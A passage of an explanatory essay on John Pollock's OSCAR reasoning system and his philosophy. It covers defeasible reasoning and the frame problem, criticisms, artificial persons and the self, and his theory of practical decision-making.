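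In one test that combines these rules, an object called Fred looks red to an observer. Merrill then says that the observer is wearing blue-tinted glasses, and later Fred looks blue. The new appearance is a reason to think that Fred has changed colour, but the glasses undercut that reason, so the program goes back to concluding that Fred is still red.

The best-known test is the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott devised in 1987 to show that the frame problem was harder than it looked. At time 20, Jones is alive and a gun pointing at Jones is loaded. At time 30 someone fires it, and firing a loaded gun causes death within ten units of time. If we assume that things stay as they are, the gun is still loaded at 30, so Jones is dead at 50. But the same assumption implies that Jones, who was alive at 20, is still alive at 50. The two conclusions defeat each other, and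 a simple defeasible reasoner cannot decide between them.

Pollock's solution was to reason about events in the order they happen and to add an undercutting defeater: when a known cause of change intervenes, the earlier state is no longer a reason to expect the later one. In the published run, OSCAR first answers that Jones is alive at time 50. It then builds the causal argument, finds the undercutter, withdraws that answer and concludes that Jones is not alive at that time. Pollock said that, as far as he knew, this was the first fully general solution to the frame problem that anyone had implemented.

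He also built a planner on the defeasible reasoner, modelling it on another planner called UCPOP. It easily solved the "flat tire problem", a standard puzzle about changing a wheel, which UCPOP could not solve. In general, though, he rated it only about equal to UCPOP and "not particularly impressive".

Most of these results are worked examples that Pollock chose himself. He thought traditional benchmarks were unsuitable for OSCAR because two systems would never encode the same problem in the same way. He may have been right, but without benchmarks his claims are hard to compare with those of his rivals.

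OSCAR also never became a working agent. By Pollock's account, the architecture had been running since the early 1990s, except for the part that would let an agent redirect its own thinking. But it was only a skeleton, with no sensors or means of acting on the world. Pollock considered these beyond his expertise and hoped to work with roboticists. His project page mentions a planetary rover only as an example of an agent that needs this kind of planning. He knew that some advanced AI courses had used the program, but was not sure who else was using it. He also hoped for commercial users. *Rational Cognition in OSCAR* (1999), his page for a lecture series in Argentina, gives a US patent number for the technology and directs companies to a firm called Artilects for a licence.

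### Criticisms

The most damaging technical objection concerns the paradox of the preface, which David Makinson published in 1965 and which closely resembles the lottery paradox. An author has good reason to believe every statement in a new book, but also good reason to believe that the book contains some mistakes, because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. If collective defeat applied here, the author would have to give up every statement.

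Pollock replied that the cases differ. If some tickets lose, the remaining ones are more likely to win. But if some statements in the book are true, the rest are no less likely to be true, and the book is less likely to contain an error. This undercuts the belief that the book contains a mistake, so the author can keep believing every statement. The drawback is that the author ends up believing the book is free of errors.

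Doerpmund (2013), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, challenges this reply with a lottery in which one draw in a hundred has no winning ticket. The 99% chance that some ticket will win is a strong reason to believe that one will. But if all the tickets except one lose, the chance that the last one wins is only about one in 10,000, because a draw with no winner is a far better explanation. By Pollock's rules, this undercuts the belief that some ticket will win, and the reasoner concludes that they will all lose.

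Doerpmund argues that the trick works against any belief that is less than certain. One only has to divide the ways the belief could be true into enough equally likely cases. For a belief with a probability of 90%, eleven cases suffice. Doerpmund suggests that Pollock could escape by refusing to assume that all the tickets but one will lose, since this is very improbable. But Pollock's answer to the preface paradox relies on the same kind of assumption, so he would have to give up that answer.

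Pollock's other defence, which Doerpmund sets aside, was to restrict the statistical syllogism to "projectible" properties. This restriction might rule out arbitrary ways of dividing up a belief, but "has a winning ticket" is a natural property of a draw, and Pollock had no good analysis of projectibility. The objection therefore seems sound for the lottery with occasional blank draws, but whether it works more generally seems unsettled.

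The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* also questions how much the program can express. Nobody appears to have used OSCAR to reason with notions such as necessity or belief, which go beyond elementary logic. Pollock tested it on fairly simple paradoxes, and the article expresses doubt that it could represent some harder ones that people discuss, such as those involving infinity. The article adds that users could translate some richer statements into first-order logic. OSCAR's replaceable rules would help, but someone would have to do the work.

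Prakken and Horty defend Pollock against the charge of needless complexity, but they also list several omissions. Pollock modelled reasoning about what to believe but not about what the law or morality requires, and he did not treat decisions as a matter of weighing arguments. He assumed that all reasons can be ranked on a single scale of strength, and he did not include arguments about how strong another argument is. He deliberately left out attacks on premises because he wanted to know what follows defeasibly from information that is already consistent, but much of the dispute in a courtroom is about the premises.

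### What became of the code and the ideas

After Pollock's death, OSCAR lay idle until Kevin O'Neill revived it. The RAIR Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute distributes O'Neill's versions for Linux and Mac. He fixed errors that the old code caused in a current Lisp system and rewrote how the code defines logical rules. His revised code produces the same output as before on Pollock's sample problems. Chun Tian maintains Pollock's *The OSCAR Project*, a copy of the code that runs on five Lisp systems.

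More people have used Pollock's ideas than his program. Prakken's ASPIC framework and its successor, ASPIC+, combine deductive and defeasible rules as Pollock did, keep both of his kinds of defeater, and add attacks on premises, which he left out. They use Dung's theory to decide which arguments to accept. Since 1993, some other researchers have used "undercut" to mean an attack on a premise, which still causes confusion.

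Pollock's rules were also unusual in AI because they were general principles, such as trusting perception, while other researchers wrote rules about particular subjects, such as birds. Prakken and Horty connect this with the philosopher Douglas Walton's "argumentation schemes", which are common patterns of argument, such as relying on an expert, that come with lists of critical questions. Many of these questions point to possible undercutting defeaters.

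Lawyers also argue this way. *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, a 2025 survey by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues in the Journal of Applied Logics, begins with a dispute over a stolen bicycle. John claims to own it because he bought it. The other side replies that he paid only €25 and so did not buy it in good faith, which undercuts the step from buying the bicycle to owning it.

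## What did Pollock say about artificial persons and how they should decide?

Pollock meant OSCAR to be the first step towards an artificial person. In *How to Build a Person* (1989), he argued that the main obstacles to building one were philosophical, and that AI researchers had failed because they were trying to copy human rationality without a theory of what it is. He thought that once they had such a theory, the rest was a matter of programming, and that the finished machine would have desires and fears and be conscious of itself.

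This conclusion depends on a view of what people are. Pollock held token physicalism, the view that every mental event, such as a particular twinge of pain, is also a physical event. He also held a form of functionalism, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its function, whatever it is made of. *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem* (Pollock, 2005) later illustrated functional concepts with the carburettor. Carburettors differ in shape and material, but all have a structure that normally feeds fuel to an engine, and one with a broken part is still a carburettor. If minds are like this, silicon could perform the functions of neurons.

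### The fable of Oscar

Pollock defended this view in the book with a story about a race of Engineers whose machines supply all their needs. One Engineer builds Oscar I, which has pain sensors that detect damage and make it fight or flee. Oscar I is like an amoeba because it reacts to damage but cannot learn to avoid it.

Oscar II has a further sensor that detects when the pain sensors are active, so it can learn what usually happens before it gets hurt, as a worm can. But it trusts whatever it perceives, so it cannot tell a machine-eating tiger from a tiger's reflection in a mirror. Oscar III can also sense the operation of its other sensors, so it can learn when they mislead it. Pollock compared it to a kitten, which soon ignores its own reflection, while a bird may attack its reflection until exhausted. In Pollock's theory of knowledge, only Oscar III can discover undercutting defeaters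 for what it seems to see.

The story ends with a population of such machines, the Oscarites, who begin to philosophise. They notice a difference between their inner states and their outward physical ones. The Oscarites describe as consciousness what the Engineers would describe as sensors monitoring other sensors. Pollock concludes that the Engineers are fictional but Oscar is real, because we are the Oscarites.

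Each new sensor has a practical use, so the fable offers a reason why creatures would become aware of their own states. It also explains how a wholly physical machine might come to believe that its mind is not physical. It is less convincing as an argument that Oscar III feels anything, because a sceptic can accept that the machine monitors its pain sensors and still ask whether it feels pain.

*Pollock on How to Build a Person* (1993), a critical notice in the journal *Dialogue*, raises a related difficulty about "qualia", the felt qualities of experiences such as seeing red. In a 1987 paper, Pollock had denied that qualia could have a purely functional description, arguing that they all play the same kind of role in rational thought, so the role cannot distinguish one from another. The reviewer called the book "highly sophisticated" but complained that by 1989 Pollock had apparently dropped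 this objection without explaining why.

### Searle's objection

Such projects had opponents who thought that computers would never think as humans do. Osman (1990), in *You will, Oscar, you will*, a review of Pollock's book for *The Spectator*, names John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, as the most notable of them.

In his main argument, from 1980, Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. By following its rules for matching symbols, this person answers written questions in Chinese so well that readers outside suspect nothing. But the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

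Pollock agreed that the computations in rational thought depend only on the form of the symbols, but he held that what a symbol refers to depends on both its role in thought and how the thinker's body is situated in the world. On this account, a robot's symbols could be about apples because its cameras connect them to apples. Searle had already considered a robot with cameras and answered that their signals would only give the person in the room more symbols to match. The two disagreed about whether such connections could ever amount to understanding, and Pollock's theory of reference does not settle that question.

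Pollock gave a more specific reply to a similar example from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1978 imagined the government of China organising its citizens to imitate a human mind for a short time. Pollock agreed that this system would have no mental states, but denied that this refutes functionalism. He argued that a functional description is correct only if the system's physical structure ensures, by the laws of nature, that it normally works as described. A system of citizens who are free to walk away does not meet this condition. If someone built a structure out of people that did meet it, Pollock thought it would no longer be obvious that the structure was not a person.

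The same reply may work against Searle's room, since the person inside can also stop following the rules. But Searle's conclusion was also about computers, and the reply does not work for an ordinary computer running the same program, because its circuits do ensure that it normally follows the program.

### Would a robot be right to think "I exist"?

Pollock looked briefly at the role of "I" in practical reasoning in "My Brother, the Machine" (1988) and returned to it in *So You Think You Exist?* (2004), written with Jenann Ismael. The 2004 paper adapts an example from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolph Lingens wakes up in the Stanford library with amnesia and finds a complete biography of Rudolph Lingens. He reads all of it, even the part about waking up in the library, without realising that it is about him. No further description could tell him, because he needs the equivalent of the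 red dot on a map that marks "you are here".

Ismael and Pollock argued that a sophisticated robot would need a symbol that works like "I". Its goals are mostly about its own future, its memories are about what it did, and it has to know what it can do. The symbol lets it combine all this information. A description such as "the first type 17 robot" would be less reliable, because in an unpredictable world the robot's builders could not be sure that it would always pick out the right machine. A chess program hardly needs such symbols, since it has only one board to think about.

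The paper argues that the symbol cannot refer to the body. In a future where doctors replace injured parts from a common store, two people might end up with each other's bodies after enough accidents, but neither would have become the other. The symbol cannot refer to a part of the head either, because people take themselves to be at the point from which they see, and a creature with eyes on long stalks might place itself in empty air. If "I" refers to anything, it seems to refer to something non-physical.

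But the robot's builders put in only physical parts, and the symbol works whether or not it refers to anything. So the robot would believe "I exist" and be wrong. Descartes's argument "I think, therefore I am" would not help, since the robot could reason the same way. Ismael and Pollock then asked why people should be any different.

They called the view that there are no selves "nolipsism" but did not endorse it. They argued that nobody can rationally give up the belief "I exist", because ordinary beliefs such as "there is an apple in front of me" depend on it. They ended by admitting they did not know what to conclude.

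The step about location seems the weakest. Ismael and Pollock answered that the creature with stalks cannot be wrong about where it is, since it would then lose all its knowledge of its surroundings. But they conceded that an agent could in principle locate objects relative to "here" without referring to itself. Such a creature could be wrong about where it is and still know where the apple is.

### Persons as things that rest on virtual machines

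Pollock tried to resolve the puzzle in *What Am I?*, his 2008 paper on virtual machines. A computer creates a virtual machine when it runs a program such as a word processor. The word processor is not the computer, because two copies can run on one computer at once, and because it ceases to exist when the user quits while the computer remains. Yet nobody concludes that word processors are made of a nonphysical substance.

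Pollock compared this to a statue and the lump of clay it consists of. Squashing the statue destroys it but not the clay. At any one moment the two are physically the same, and they differ only in what it takes for each to survive. In Pollock's terms, the statue "supervenes" on the clay, and a virtual machine supervenes on a computer in the same way.

He suggested that thinking, too, is the operation of a virtual machine, which runs on the body. But he denied that a person is this machine. A virtual machine is defined partly by its rules for passing from state to state, so any change in the rules produces a different machine. Yet if a stroke took away someone's words for vegetables and left every other ability intact, as can happen, no one would say they had become a different person. Pollock therefore held that a person supervenes on a cognitive machine and can pass from one such machine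 to another, as a statue can come to be made of different clay.

On this account people are physical, so Pollock could say that he, and not only his body, weighed 170 pounds. But there may be no fact about exactly when a person ceases to exist. His examples were advanced Alzheimer's disease and a long coma from which the patient finally recovers.

Both papers hold that a sophisticated thinker needs "I" and that the word does not refer to the body, but they differ on whether it refers to anything. In 2004 the only serious candidates for what it refers to seemed to be the body, a part of it, or something non-physical. The later paper adds a physical thing that is distinct from the body, so a robot with the right cognitive machine would be correct to believe that it exists. Pollock had never endorsed nolipsism, but he no longer accepted the argument for it.

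Pollock conceded that his account of word processors may be as much a way of making sense of how people talk as a true answer to what word processors are. A defender of nolipsism could still reply that the same might apply to persons.

He also revised his view of token physicalism. He still identified individual events in a virtual machine with physical events, but he now called it "odd" to say that some physical items are pains and others are not without explaining what makes the difference.

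### Artilects

Pollock called an artificial rational agent an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with coining the word, but this is doubtful because De Garis (1989) had already used it in *What If AI Succeeds?*, in the summer issue of *AI Magazine*. Pollock was using it by 1996, when *We have the technology* (1996), a Times Higher Education review of *Cognitive Carpentry*, reported that his company, Artilects, was applying OSCAR to medical decision support. He may have invented the word independently.

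The two men also meant different things by "artilect." Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, meant "godlike" machines, and in *The Artilect War* he predicted that humanity would be bitterly divided over whether to build them. Pollock wanted a machine that reasons about as well as a person.

On his project page, Pollock distinguished two kinds of agent. "Goal-oriented" agents carry out narrow tasks, such as winning at chess, and it hardly matters how they do it. "Anthropomorphic" agents, the kind OSCAR was for, help people with their own thinking and decisions, so their conclusions have to be rational by human standards. A doctor who consults a program about a diagnosis, for example, needs reasoning that a doctor can accept.

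Pollock did not think artificial persons had to copy every detail of human thought. He noted that psychologists say people have a built-in rule for inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P, but none for inferring "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". He saw nothing wrong with building both rules into a machine.

According to Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, Pollock believed that a complete system of this kind would have thoughts and feelings much as people do, and so would have the same moral standing as a human being. No statement by Pollock has been found on whether such machines might be dangerous or how people should control them.

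### What should a limited agent value?

An artificial person would also have to decide what to do. In the standard theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), Pollock argued that this is wrong for real agents and proposed changes to the values, the probabilities and what agents compare.

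Philosophers usually derive the values from an agent's preferences among outcomes. Pollock thought this computationally impossible because there are so many combinations to consider that nobody could store a ranking of all the outcomes. He had already objected to the Bayesians that their approach required too many combinations.

In *Cognitive Carpentry* he had started from something simpler, a feeling of how much an agent likes the situation it believes it is in. Agents also need short cuts, which he called "quick and inflexible" modules. People pull their hands from a flame without deliberating, and they come to like or dislike features of situations without working out what those features lead to. Reasoning can correct the short cuts, but not always easily. Pollock traced irrational behaviour to people's difficulty in overriding likings acquired by conditioning.

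### Newcomb's problem

Pollock wanted the probabilities to be objective and to reflect what an action causes. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A player sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. The player may take the closed box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

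If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and those who take both receive $11,000. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

In "A Resource-Bounded Agent Addresses the Newcomb Problem", Pollock argued that both lines of thought raise relevant considerations but that neither is a complete argument. Attempts to complete them had relied on mistaken decision principles. He thought that a better argument has to consider how the predictor makes its prediction, and that this argument supports a form of causal decision theory. Under causal theories, agents should consider what their actions bring about and ignore what those actions merely indicate. This normally means taking both boxes. Critics point out that people who do so can expect to end up with less money.

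### Choosing plans instead of actions

Pollock also objected that expected value, as usually defined, assumes that the agent can perform the action. Suppose a safe contains $1 million and its lock has a million possible combinations. Opening it would be worth $1 million, but trying to open it is worth only about $1 to someone who has one try and does not know the combination. An agent may even be unable to try, for instance because of paralysis. Pollock proposed a different measure, called "expected utility", to allow for both kinds of inability.

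He also argued that agents should choose whole plans and then follow them, since many actions are worthwhile only in combination with others. But plans are hard to compare, because some cover more than others and they can affect one another.

In another invented example, plan A is worth 10 and plan B is worth 6, and neither affects the other, so carrying out both is worth 16. An agent that only compares individual plans will choose A and needlessly give up B. Now add plan C, which is worth 12 but leaves no time for A or B. C is worth more than either A or B alone, but less than the two together. If A and B need the same car at the same time, however, the pair may be worth no more than 10.

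Pollock rejected the proposal that an agent should compare only complete plans, which cover everything it will do, and choose the best. He argued that there may be no best plan, since an agent may always be able to improve a plan by adding to it. Even if there is a best plan, no real agent could find it in the time available.

His alternative was "locally global planning". The agent merges everything it has decided to do into one master plan and judges a proposed change by its effect on the whole:

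gain = expected value of the changed master plan − expected value of the present one

In the example, an agent that has adopted A gains 6 by adding B. If it then considers replacing both with C, the gain is 12 − 16 = −4, so it keeps A and B. The method is "local" because the agent makes one limited change at a time, and it never has to search through every possible plan.

Recalculating the value of the whole master plan after every change would still take too long, so Pollock had the agent estimate it by defeasible reasoning. For instance, the agent could provisionally add the values of two plans, then correct the total if it discovers that they conflict. Planning therefore never finishes, just as OSCAR's reasoning about what to believe may never finish. The agent acts on the best master plan it has so far, which may not be close to the best available.

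### Hitchcock's criticisms

In *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* (2002), the philosopher David Hitchcock raised several objections to the 1995 version of Pollock's theory of practical reasoning. He considered the theory better than its main rivals, partly because it lets people criticise their own desires, as addicts often do. But he objected to Pollock's assumption that a rational agent does whatever it most wants to do at the moment. People who must ration food or water to survive, for example, may badly want to drink now and have only a weak desire to wait. Pollock seems to have thought that in a fully rational agent, reasoning would remove the stronger desire. Hitchcock answered that it would also be rational to keep the desire and override it.

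Hitchcock complained more broadly that the theory is incomplete because it is "solipsistic", "egoistic" and "unsocial". An agent may like situations in which other people do well, which partly answers the charge of egoism. Ismael and Pollock accepted that people can want world peace, but they considered even this goal self-centred because each person wants peace in his or her own world.

The charge that the theory is unsocial is harder to answer, and it seems to apply to locally global planning too. Hitchcock counted group decisions, such as those of a town government or a company's board, as practical reasoning. Each member of a board may have a master plan, but the board cannot work out what to do from a rule for improving each of those plans separately.
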